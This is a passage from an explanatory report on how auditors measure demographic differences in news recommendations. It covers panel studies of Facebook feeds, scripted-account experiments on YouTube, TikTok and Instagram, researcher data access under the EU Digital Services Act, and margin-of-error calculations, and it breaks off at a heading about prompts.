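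The smallest community, C, had the most accurate lists, although one might expect a model trained to minimise total error to favour the largest. C also had the least varied lists, so it looks favoured on accuracy but neglected on variety. These results don't show whether women or older readers were worse off, because the demographics of C's members are unknown. Behavioural groups can help a publisher find badly served readers without collecting sensitive data, but the publisher can't use them to compare demographic groups.

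### Four kinds of record

Auditors can get records of people's feeds from the people themselves, from scripted accounts, from a platform's interface for researchers, or from the platform's own logs.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | Real people's feeds, along with their survey answers | People who refuse, and posts deleted before collection |
| Scripted account | Every item in the order it arrived | Real people's habits and long histories |
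| Research interface | Public posts from across a platform, with counts of views and reactions | Which people saw each post, and many of the posts themselves |
| Internal logs | Exposures and clicks for every user, if the company keeps both | Traits the company never recorded, and news read elsewhere |

A panel is usually the best choice for an outsider who wants to know whether real groups see different news. The Markup, a US news organisation, used one to study Facebook for this reason. Many panels rely on data donation, in which people give researchers records of their own feeds or browsing. Posts can disappear before the donation, but software can prevent this loss by saving each post as it appears.

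Scripted accounts have no labelling error, because the auditor decides what age or gender each one states. This makes them useful for testing what changes a recommender's output, as researchers have done on YouTube. They can't show how common a difference is among real users, and a platform may detect them and treat them differently.

Internal logs are the most complete record, but a company may share only part of them. Steindl's data from DER STANDARD listed the articles that people opened but not the ones they scrolled past, so Steindl couldn't calculate a click-through rate. A company can also release totals for each group instead of individual records. Facebook did this by demographic group for views, shares and reactions to links, in a dataset that Yang and colleagues compare with their own. Facebook's dataset didn't include race or any location more specific than country.

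### How research interfaces differ from what users see

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how much of a feed researchers can recover through the platforms' official interfaces. They ran one scripted account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election, both set up to engage mainly with political posts. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts, all public. Between March and June 2025, they searched for the same posts through the interfaces and could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

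The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and about half the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta cut the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that 97.5% of the posts came from accounts that meet the latest minimum. Researchers could retrieve at most that share, since posts can be missing for other reasons.

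Deletion is one of those reasons, and it is especially important for public-affairs news. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again on 4 March 2025, 79% of the non-political posts were still online but only 54% of the political ones. Losses like these can make a gap between groups look smaller. If one group's feed was 30% political and another's was 20%, the posts still online would be 22.5% and 14.5% political, so a 10-point gap would look like 8 points. Removal rates may be lower outside election periods, and two accounts are too few to measure how much the rates vary.

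The interfaces also leave out most of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 data fields, while the interface supplied 100. A 2023 comparison for TikTok found 186 fields in the browser and 32 in the interface. Some of the missing fields appear, from their names, to record content warnings, fact-checks and limits on a post's reach. The interfaces also omit stories and live video because they update too slowly to capture them.

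Even a complete interface would be hard to use for a demographic audit. Meta bans researchers from linking its data to outside data without written approval, and TikTok bans linking at the level of individual users or devices. An auditor therefore can't simply join a panel's survey answers to the platform's records. Quotas also limit researchers to following a few people's feeds at a time. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week and TikTok 1,000 a day, while each scripted account saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour each day.

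### What researchers can legally demand

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or human rights, offer a feed without profiling, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services. It was added as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services, according to a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

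The same talk listed discrimination among the risks that platforms must consider. A large demographic gap in political news could therefore be relevant both as possible discrimination and as a risk to civic discourse. But the Act sets no limit on how much the news shown to two groups may differ. Ordinary newspapers are too small for these rules, so researchers who want their logs still have to ask for them.

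Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) requires platforms to provide publicly accessible data to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, and most platforms do so through the interfaces that Bekavac and Mayer tested. Article 40(4) covers data that aren't public, which could include records of what different groups saw. To get these data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, data security and the study's purpose before it sends the platform a request. The detailed rules for this route took effect in October 2025.

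These rights are still hard to use. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", and that platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised and ready-made datasets. The Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, and has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of Article 40(12). *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researcher access.

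EU data protection law makes some labels harder to collect than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and research under a law with suitable safeguards. Age and gender are ordinary personal data, so an auditor needs a legal basis for using them but not one of these exceptions. Guessing someone's ethnicity from a name doesn't avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the ban also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly.

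The Commission proposed amending these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing GDPR rules still applied.

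The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 40, so an American team can't compel a platform to hand over its logs and has to rely on volunteers, scripted accounts or whatever the company agrees to share. It can apply under the EU Act, which doesn't restrict access by nationality, but its research must concern risks in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms have rejected applications on the grounds that the research didn't exclusively serve that purpose. A team that wants to compare what Black and white Americans see on Instagram therefore has no right to Meta's records, although it may be able to get the demographic labels from voter files.

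## Comparing the feeds of real users

To compare what different groups are shown, auditors recruit a panel, record its members' feeds, label each member by group, compare how often some kind of story appears in each group's feeds, and calculate how much chance could have affected the result. The main published examples come from Facebook between late 2020 and 2023. Facebook has changed its feed since then, so the findings describe an earlier version, but anyone building a panel today would face the same problems.

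### From recruitment to a margin of error

Recruitment is hard, as The Markup found with its Citizen Browser panel. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) reports that a survey company invited a representative sample of American adults and offered to pay them. Members had to use Facebook, own a desktop or laptop computer with the Chrome browser, and install an app that recorded their feeds. About 95% of the people approached never finished registering, many because they didn't trust the app. In December 2020 the panel was 9% Black and 6% Latino, compared with 12% and 16% of American adults. Biden voters outnumbered Trump voters by more than two to one.

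An auditor can give extra weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this only corrects the panel's balance on traits that were measured. If people who distrust researchers don't join the panel and also get different news, giving more weight to similar people who did join won't make up for the missing feeds.

The Citizen Browser app opened Facebook in its own signed-in browser one to three times a day and saved the top of the feed. This method samples heavy and light users at a similar rate, but it can capture posts on days when the person never looked at Facebook. In *What News Do People Get on Social Media?* (2024), Chouaki, Chakraborty and colleagues instead used their browser extension, CheckMyNews, which recorded news posts as people scrolled and checked every half second which posts were on the screen. This record is closer to what people saw, but heavy users supply far more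 of the data. Neither tool worked on phones.

Both teams asked people for their demographics, which avoids most of the label errors from guessing them. They could then compare groups in two ways. The simpler is to count how many people in each group received a story at least once, but this depends on how long each person stayed in the study. Suppose a post has a 0.4% chance of appearing in a person's feed each day. About 7% of people with 18 days of captures will receive it, but only 3.5% of people with nine days. If members of one group drop out sooner, that group will look less exposed to the story even if its feeds are the same.

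The other way to compare the groups is the parity gap, the difference between their average shares of a topic. The share is calculated for each person and then averaged, because pooling all the posts would let the people with the most posts dominate the result. CheckMyNews users received 303 news posts on average, but the median was 57, so some feeds were many times larger than most.

For the first measure, the usual 95% margin of error on a gap between groups A and B is

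margin = 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is the proportion of a group's members who received the story and n is the number of members. The auditor must count people here, because 500 posts from one man's feed are still evidence about only one man. The margin covers chance alone. It leaves out any bias from who agreed to join.

### Health agencies' COVID-19 advertisements

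In 2021 The Markup used Citizen Browser to examine who was receiving official information about COVID-19. Its reporters collected 4,104 sponsored posts about vaccines or COVID-19 safety that appeared between 1 December 2020 and 1 March 2021. Public health agencies were the source of 464 of these posts. At least one of the agencies' posts had reached 3% of Black panelists, compared with 6.6% of white panelists, 6.7% of Latino panelists and 9.5% of Asian panelists.

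The article reports a total of more than 2,500 panelists but not the size of each group. If the racial mix stayed the same as in December 2020 while the panel grew to 2,500, it had about 227 Black, 1,914 white, 140 Latino and 101 Asian members. These estimates give the following margins.

| Group | Estimated members | Received an agency's post | Gap with Black members | 95% interval for the gap |
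| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 227 | 3.0% | – | – |
| White | 1,914 | 6.6% | 3.6 points | 1.1 to 6.1 |
| Latino | 140 | 6.7% | 3.7 points | −1.0 to 8.4 |
| Asian | 101 | 9.5% | 6.5 points | 0.4 to 12.6 |

The gap between Black and white panelists is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weak. Three per cent of 227 is about seven people, and if nine had received a post, the interval would have included zero. The formula for that interval is also imprecise when counts are this small. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval of 0.3 to 5.6 points.

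Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Black panelists. Doubling the white group would cut the margin of error only from 2.5 points to 2.4, while doubling the Black group would cut it to 1.9. A team with money for another 200 people should recruit them from the smaller group.

Facebook's spokesperson, Dani Lever, replied that the panel had too few participants to reflect accurately who sees ads on Facebook. A sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers, so it matters little that Facebook has roughly 220 million American users. In *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021), The Markup later compared data from 1,315 panelists in the third quarter of that year with Facebook's own report, and found that the web domains that reached the most panelists matched those in the report. This is good evidence for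 the panel as a whole, but little evidence that its roughly 227 Black members resembled Black Facebook users in general, so Lever's objection has more force for the comparison by race.

Lever also said that Facebook doesn't let advertisers target people by race or use data on race to decide who sees an ad. That policy doesn't rule out proxies for race. Facebook had removed its "ethnic affinity" and "multicultural affinity" categories after earlier investigations, but The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) documents advertisers using many other interests as proxies.

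These posts were advertisements, so the agencies chose whom to target, and Facebook's software then chose which of those people received each ad. Neither Facebook nor the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the main federal health agency, answered The Markup's questions about the targeting. The gap therefore can't be attributed to Facebook's software alone, and it isn't evidence about how Facebook ranked ordinary news.

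Geography is another possible cause, because a state health department has little reason to advertise outside its state. Posts from HHS, a national agency, reached 1.5% of Black panelists and 4.5% of white panelists, so local campaigns don't explain the whole difference, although 1.5% is only three or four people. HHS posts reached less than 1% of Asian panelists. Roughly nine in ten of the Asian panelists who received an agency's post must have received it only from other agencies, so their high overall rate may partly reflect where they lived.

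A general shortage of ads doesn't explain the gap either. The Markup's *Who Sees More Ads on Facebook?* counted the ads in each capture over the same months and found that Black panelists had the highest average of any racial group. Women averaged 2.19 ads per capture and men 2.08. People aged 25 to 34 had the most, and those aged 45 to 54 the fewest. The largest differences were between states, from about 1.9 in Iowa to almost 2.4 in Georgia, which is another reason to compare people who live in the same place.

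### Women and men, millennials and boomers

The Markup also used the same panel to build *Split Screen* (2021), a public tool for comparing the news sources, stories, hashtags and group suggestions that reached different kinds of people from December 2020 to June 2022. *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* explains the method and reports on the first three months, when 2,601 people took part. It compares 1,542 women with 1,058 men, 592 millennials (born between 1981 and 1996) with 807 boomers (born between 1946 and 1964), and Biden voters with Trump voters.

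For each item, the tool calculates the percentage of each group that received it and subtracts one percentage from the other. If a story reached 5% of men and 11% of women, the gap would be 6 points. By default the tool covers two weeks at a time. It ignores items that reached fewer than seven people or 1% of the two groups combined, whichever is greater. It also uses only the top seven posts in each capture, so a story in eighth place counts as absent.

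Most gaps were small, with a median of 3 points across 17,332 comparisons. The most common gap was between 1 and 2 points, and The Markup treated anything above 17 points as an outlier. These figures pool all three pairings, including Biden and Trump voters, so they don't show the typical gap between women and men or between millennials and boomers.

Chance accounts for some of the 3 points. Suppose a story reaches 3% of women and 3% of men on Facebook. Even if every panelist had been active, the measured gender gap would have a margin of error of 1.3 points. The same calculation gives 1.8 points for the two generations. The median member stayed for only 42 days, so fewer people took part in any one fortnight. If only half were active, the margins would grow to about 1.9 and 2.6 points. The tool measures the size of each gap regardless of which group is ahead, so random gaps in either direction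 push the median up.

Chance matters even more for the stories at the top of the page, because the tool ranks stories by the size of the gap, and among thousands of stories some will have large gaps by luck. An auditor can check for this by randomly shuffling the labels "woman" and "man" among the panelists, recalculating every gap and noting the largest. If the auditor repeats this a thousand times, a gap in the original data deserves attention if it exceeds the largest shuffled gap in at least 95% of the shuffles.

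The Markup warned that "none of our observations should be treated as causal claims" about Facebook's targeting. Its reporters didn't account for the panelists' friends or the groups they had joined, and counted a story the same way whether a news outlet, a group or a friend had posted it.

### Four routes into a feed

Chouaki and colleagues recorded how each story arrived. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to keep CheckMyNews running for six weeks around the 2020 election. Of the 889 people who agreed, 472 were active enough to include. These people received 143,129 news posts by four routes:

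- **Followed outlets** posted 44% of them. The user had chosen to follow the outlet's page.
- **Friends, groups and other pages** shared 42%.
- **Advertisers** paid for 8%.
- **Facebook's suggestions**, which carried the label "Suggested for you", made up 6%.

The last figure understates the influence of Facebook's software, which also decides which posts from friends and followed pages appear near the top. The routes still help to locate a gap. If the gap appears only among posts from followed outlets, the auditor should first check which outlets people follow. If it also appears among suggestions, Facebook's selection is involved, although those suggestions depend partly on what people clicked before.

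Chouaki and colleagues compared how Democrats and Republicans reacted to news posts, but didn't publish exposure results by age, gender, race or education. Amieur, Chouaki and colleagues published those results in a follow-up, *A Comparative Study of News Exposure and Consumption On and Off Facebook* (2025). They used the same extension and months of data to compare the news in people's feeds with the articles they opened on news sites. Their main outcome was the share of a person's news that came from outlets with a record of spreading misinformation, according to two rating services. The share was 5.9% for news posts on Facebook and 2.6% for articles read elsewhere. They didn't compare the topics of the news.

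They then estimated how this share varied with each trait, controlling for the other traits and for party, religion, type of community and four psychological scores. The table gives their coefficients. A positive coefficient means a larger share of misinformation sources than in the comparison group, and an asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

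| Trait (comparison group) | All Facebook news | News sites | Followed outlets | Friends, groups, other pages | Ads | Suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White (non-white) | 0.00 | 0.04* | −0.35 | 0.09 | −0.47* | 0.39 |
| Men (women) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Aged 25–34 (18–24) | 0.51 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Aged 35–44 (18–24) | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.62* | 0.18 | −0.47* |
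| Aged 45–54 (18–24) | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Over 55 (18–24) | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.35 | −0.39 | 0.04 | −0.53 |
| High school (graduate degree) | 0.91* | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.79* | 0.39 | 0.62* |
| Community college (graduate degree) | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.87* | 0.81 | −0.71 |
| Undergraduate (graduate degree) | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

The clearest difference is by education. The coefficient for people with no more than a high school education is 0.91, three times its standard error. This isn't in percentage points, but if the model used the logit scale, as is usual for shares like these, someone in this group would get about 12% of their news from such sources when a graduate got 5%. The estimate is imprecise because the main Facebook analysis covered 264 people, of whom only about 48 would have had that level of education.

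The result also held when Amieur and colleagues scored each outlet's credibility from 0 to 100 instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. With these scores, people with undergraduate degrees also received significantly more low-scoring news than those with graduate degrees.

The evidence on age is weaker. Amieur and colleagues list people aged 25 to 34 among the groups with more exposure, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level and weakened when they used credibility scores. People aged 35 to 44 received less misinformation through friends and suggestions, but their overall share was not clearly different. Gender made no clear difference by any route. White people read slightly more from misinformation sources on news sites and received a smaller share from them in ads, but race made no difference to their Facebook news as a whole.

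Eight of the 54 coefficients in the table are statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance. Three of the eight concern people with a high school education, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that group than for the scattered results on age and race.

Amieur and colleagues also measured the balance between left- and right-leaning sources, and found no significant differences by age, gender, race or education on Facebook or elsewhere. When misinformation posts appeared, people aged 25 to 54 kept them on screen longer than the youngest group did. On news sites, white people and those with a community college education spent slightly longer on articles from misinformation sources.

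Chouaki and colleagues describe their sample as 65% male, while Amieur and colleagues describe theirs as 65% female, although both recruited through Prolific for the same period. One of the papers may have swapped the labels. The gender coefficients are so small that reversing them would not change the conclusions much, but the discrepancy is a good reason to publish the number of people in each group beside every result.

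Amieur and colleagues suggest that Facebook's algorithms may amplify misinformation for certain groups, because several traits predicted exposure on Facebook but not reading elsewhere. This inference is weak because a significant result in one place and an insignificant one in another don't establish that the two differ. They would need to test the difference directly. Another possible explanation, for people with a high school education, is that their friends share more from these outlets, since the largest coefficient for this group is for posts from friends, groups and other pages. The coefficient for suggestions is better evidence that Facebook's selection contributed, but suggestions were rare, and 38% of users in the 2024 study received no suggested news.

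Reading habits also complicate the comparison. Amieur and colleagues split each person's data into an earlier and a later period. People who had read more misinformation on news sites in the earlier period received more of it on Facebook in the later one, even after the analysis accounted for the misinformation they had consumed on Facebook. Tracking software on news sites could explain the link, as they point out, but so could a lasting taste for certain stories.

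### The topics that groups follow

*Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (Couto and Garimella, 2024) compared topics, whereas the studies described so far compared single stories, ads or the quality of sources. Couto and Garimella asked 1,261 Americans to donate the list of public pages and groups they followed, which took each person less than five minutes and cost $2,500 in total. From the roughly 251,000 entries in these lists, they took a random tenth and downloaded the approximately 32 million posts that those pages and groups published between October 2022 and September 2023. They analysed the 16.6 million posts in English, using software to identify political posts and sort the rest into topics, and weighted the results to match the population.

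About 17% of the posts were political. The share was 12% for people aged 18 to 24 and 24% for those aged 65 and over. It was about 14% for Hispanic people and 20% for white and Asian people, and it was higher for men than for women. Leaving out posts in Spanish may have lowered the Hispanic figure slightly. Some other topics were also significantly more common for particular groups:

| Group | Topics that were more common |
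| --- | --- |
| Men | Cars, basketball, cryptocurrencies, gadgets |
| Women | Cooking, baking, home decor, skin care, jewellery, bags, family, animals, horoscopes, the Kardashians |
| White | US politics, social issues, weather, parks, art, birdwatching, brewing, films, British royalty |
| Black | Civil rights, basketball, wrestling, college sports, family, films, the Kardashians |
| Asian | Bollywood, cricket |
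| Hispanic | Horoscopes |
| 18–24 | Climate change, friendship, horoscopes, cute babies |
| 65 and over | Migrants at the border, the Bud Light boycott, Christianity, the lottery, animals |

A recommender might show young and old people equal amounts of public-affairs news, and so pass a parity test on that topic, while showing one group mostly stories about climate change and the other mostly border policy.

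Couto and Garimella measured what the pages published, which can be very different from what Facebook showed. If a woman follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and a bakery that posts once, the newspaper accounts for 98% of the posts in this measure, but her feed might contain one post from each. The measure also leaves out posts from friends, ads and suggestions. Couto and Garimella note that Facebook has moved towards a feed like TikTok's, with more posts from pages that people don't follow. Lists of followed pages are therefore probably a poorer guide to feeds now than they were in 2023.

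### What a gap means when friends and followed pages differ

Even so, these lists show how large a gap can exist before any ranking. If Facebook had filled each feed by picking at random from the posts of followed pages, the oldest users would have received twice as large a share of political posts as the youngest. An auditor comparing only the finished feeds might have attributed this gap to the ranking.

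An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose people who follow a political page get 30% political stories, and everyone else gets 10%, whatever their gender. If 60% of men and 40% of women follow such a page, the averages are

men: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

women: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

A panel would find a 4-point gap between men and women, although the system treats them identically when they follow the same kinds of page. The gap disappears if the auditor compares male followers with female followers, and male non-followers with female non-followers.

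That adjustment compares only people with similar follows, which can hide part of the system's influence. If Facebook had suggested political pages to men more often than to women, the difference in following would be partly Facebook's doing, and the adjustment would remove it from the result. An auditor should therefore report the gap both before and after the adjustment, and compare the suggestions separately. Citizen Browser's data allow that separate comparison for Facebook groups, since it recorded an average of 31 group suggestions in each capture.

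How much the cause of a difference between groups' feeds matters depends on the standard of fairness. If the standard is a minimum amount of public-affairs news or health information, a group whose feeds fall short is poorly informed by Facebook, whether the cause is its friends, the advertisers or the ranking. A panel that resembles the group can establish this. If the standard is that the ranker must not treat similar people differently because of their race or gender, a gap between panelists is only a reason to investigate, because the ranker also uses people's friends, followed pages and histories, which differ between groups.

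## Testing recommenders with matched accounts and matched prompts

Members of a panel differ in their friends, the pages they follow and their past clicks. An auditor has to remove those differences to find out whether a recommender treats similar people differently because of gender or age. The auditor can do this by creating accounts for invented users, or writing prompts for a language model, that differ only in one demographic signal. The auditor then compares the recommendations.

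### Changing one signal at a time

Two identical accounts rarely get identical feeds, because new items keep arriving and recommenders add some variety at random. An auditor therefore needs a pair of identical accounts alongside the pair that differs:

effect of the signal = mismatch between unlike accounts − mismatch between identical accounts

Suppose 40% of the videos shown to an account registered as male are never shown to a matching account registered as female. If 35% also differ between two matching accounts that are both registered as male, only about 5 percentage points can come from the stated gender.

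In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran a control with two scripted accounts that behaved identically. They started both accounts at the same time, and each scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. They used the mismatch between the two feeds as the noise level. In their other tests, one account differed in a single respect, such as its location or how long it watched certain videos.

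A mismatch score shows that two feeds differ, but not which one has more political items. To find that out, the auditor sets up many accounts for each group and compares the average share of political items between groups. The margin of error then depends on the number of accounts, as it depends on the number of people in a panel.

The auditor also has to choose how to convey the trait. For gender, they can declare it in the account settings, or leave the setting blank and watch videos that mostly attract one gender. If the feed changes when only the declared gender changes, the system is using that attribute or something inferred from it, but if it changes with the viewing history, the system may be responding to interests, as it is meant to.

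Auditors also need to check that the platform registers what their test accounts do. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels for three days, then checked whether the recommended videos reflected that leaning. Accounts whose recommendations didn't reflect it got up to two more days of training. Mosnar and colleagues used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts, and found that TikTok may have ignored some of the likes and follows. The follow button didn't seem to work on the website even for ordinary users. Without those records, an auditor could easily conclude that following an account has no effect on the feed.

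### YouTube accounts with gendered interests

In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied political news using 160 scripted accounts. They gave half the accounts, which they call male-coded, interests that mostly attract men on YouTube (cars, sport and gaming). The other half, which they call female-coded, got the categories "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs", which attract more women. All the accounts also watched "News & Politics", and the researchers kept their creation times, software and viewing rules the same.

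Each account began with ten seed videos, eight from its gendered categories and two from News & Politics. The program had to play more than 80% of each video, up to 45 minutes. It then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. At each step it recorded the recommended videos and clicked one, aiming for gendered categories 80% of the time and politics 20% of the time. It varied the time between clicks to resemble human browsing.

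The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. Tan and colleagues based their main comparison on the last 50 steps, when the recommendations were more likely to have settled. Political news made up 17.2% of recommendations for the average female-coded account and 13.4% for the average male-coded one.

Individual accounts varied a lot around those averages, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 7.8 points. With 80 accounts in each group, the 3.8-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 6.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The gap was almost the same when the researchers used the last 30, 40, 60 or 70 steps, and they describe it as relatively modest.

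The political videos also covered different subjects. Tan and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 mini to sort them into 21 issues, and checked a tenth of its labels by hand. Its issue labels matched the human coders' 89% of the time. The table gives each issue's share of political recommendations in each group, with the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

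| Issue | Male-coded accounts | Female-coded accounts | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% | 0.043 |
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% | below 0.001 |
| Government operations | 10.2% | 9.3% | 0.35 |
| Economy | 4.6% | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Transport | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.020 |
| Science and technology | 3.0% | 4.7% | 0.023 |
| Agriculture | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.007 |

International affairs and culture also had significantly larger shares for the female-coded accounts. But with 21 issues, about one should pass the usual 5% test by chance. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 21 = 0.0024. Law and crime still passes easily, but defence, transport, science and agriculture don't.

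The ideology of recommended political videos differed less clearly between female-coded and male-coded accounts. Neutral videos made up 70.9% of political recommendations for female-coded accounts and 63.3% for male-coded ones. Left-leaning videos made up 18.0% and 22.9%, respectively, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Right-leaning videos made up about 12% for both groups.

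Male-coded accounts were also more likely than female-coded accounts to see the same political videos as each other. Tan and colleagues linked any two accounts that were shown more than 20 of the same political videos in the last 50 steps. This linked 29% of the possible pairs of male-coded accounts and 20% of the possible female-coded pairs. When they shuffled the group labels a thousand times, a gap that large rarely appeared.

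### What the YouTube gap measures

The accounts differed only in what they watched, so none of the differences that Tan and colleagues call gender bias can come from a declared gender. A man who watches make-up tutorials would have a female-coded account. The experiment therefore shows that YouTube recommends different political news to people with different hobbies, and these hobbies are each more common among one gender.

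Part of the gap may have little to do with politics at all. In the last 50 steps, videos from the accounts' own interest categories filled 53.0% of recommendations for male-coded accounts and 48.1% for female-coded ones, leaving 47.0% and 51.9% for everything else. Political news took about 28.5% of that remainder for the male-coded accounts. If their interests had left as much room as the female-coded accounts' did, political news would have made up

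0.285 × 51.9% = 14.8%

of their recommendations instead of 13.4%. On this rough calculation, about 1.4 of the 3.8 points come from cars, sport and gaming taking up more of the feed. YouTube may simply have more such videos to offer. The team behind *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges a similar limit, because the supply of Republican and Democratic videos was not equal either.

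The difference in crime and defence coverage may also have an innocent explanation. People who watch videos about cars and gaming may choose more videos about police and the military, and a recommender that learns from co-viewing would then suggest more of those videos to every new account with the same interests. The paper's simulation shows that such gaps can grow from a small preference for similar accounts, but Tan and colleagues don't claim that YouTube's recommender works this way.

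The gap between real men and women would also be smaller than the gap between the accounts, since plenty of women watch gaming and plenty of men don't. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men watch like the female-coded accounts, and everyone else watches like the male-coded ones. The averages would be

women: 0.6 × 17.2% + 0.4 × 13.4% = 15.7%

men: 0.3 × 17.2% + 0.7 × 13.4% = 14.5%

which leaves a gap of only about 1.1 points. Its direction also differs from what one might expect from the Facebook data, where men followed pages with a higher share of political posts than women did. If a platform had to guarantee everyone a minimum of public-affairs news, the male-coded accounts would be the ones more at risk of falling short.

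A better experiment would vary the two signals independently. Forty accounts would be declared male and watch gaming videos, 40 would be declared female and watch gaming videos, and the other 80 would be split the same way but watch style videos. Comparing male and female accounts with the same interest would isolate the effect of declared gender, and comparing gaming and style accounts of the same declared gender would isolate the effect of interest. Overall, each comparison would still have 80 accounts on each side, so the design needs no more accounts than Tan and colleagues used. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed*, the University of Potsdam ran a larger audit, with 268 automated profiles on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X that varied in gender, political affinity and interests.

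### Accounts that state a gender or an age

In *You See It, They Don't*, Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber (2026) did set a gender in the account settings, but they studied comments rather than the choice of stories. In March 2025 Instagram's owner, Meta, announced that it was using an AI system to personalize the order of comments under each post. Comments near the top can affect whether people believe a story, so two readers of the same post could form different impressions of it.

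The researchers made four accounts, one each for a female Democrat, a female Republican, a male Democrat and a male Republican. They gave all four the same date of birth and a meaningless username, and manually followed politicians from one party or the other. The accounts opened the same 200 posts, half from ten news outlets such as CNN and Fox News, and half from ten accounts about subjects like sport, food and pets. Each account opened the posts once from a New York connection and once from a Texas one, which gave eight sets of comments to compare. The analysis covered the top ten comments under each post.

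For any two sets, the score is

variation = comments that appear in only one set ÷ all comments in both sets

If two accounts each see ten comments and have nine in common, two of the 20 comments shown have no match, so the score is 10%. The average across all pairs was 12%, so most people would see nearly the same comments. After adjusting for follower counts, comment counts and the differences between accounts, Nutakki and colleagues estimated a score of 6% for news posts and 17% for other posts. Gender, party and location each changed the score by only a few percentage points.

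The order of comments varied much more. When the researchers also counted a comment as different if it appeared in a different position, a preliminary analysis gave scores of about 50% for news and 70% for other posts. They didn't report whether gender explained those differences in order.

The small gender effect is weak evidence that Instagram ignores gender. The accounts were new, so Instagram had little data on them, and each gender had only two accounts, so one odd account could distort the result. No two sets came from identical accounts in the same place, so there is no direct measure of noise. The score also only counts differences, so even a large gender effect wouldn't have shown, for example, whether women saw more hostile comments than men.

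Other audits have varied age. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) paired TikTok accounts registered to minors with accounts registered to adults, matching each pair on interest, gender, location and time. Three pairs collected 7,095 videos over ten days, of which 1,346 were commercial in some way. The minors got fewer ads bought through TikTok's own advertising system than the adults, and those ads showed no sign of matching their interests, which is consistent with the EU Digital Services Act's ban on targeting ads at minors through profiling.

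Promotional videos from influencers and brands fall outside the Act's definition of an ad, and those shown to minors did match the account's interests. The match was five to eight times as strong as for formal ads shown to adults, and strongest when the creator had not labelled the video as promotion. A stated age can therefore change one part of a feed without changing another. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of these differences across TikTok, and Solarova and colleagues didn't examine news.

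*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) describes another experiment by Eltaher and co-authors on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. Mosnar and colleagues report that an earlier test of TikTok's phone app by Kaplan and Sapiezynski found that age affected content and ads more than other demographic traits did. Stated age is clearly worth testing in any audit of news feeds, but differences in ads or harmful videos don't measure how much political news each age group gets.

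### Prompts that imply a reader's gender or age

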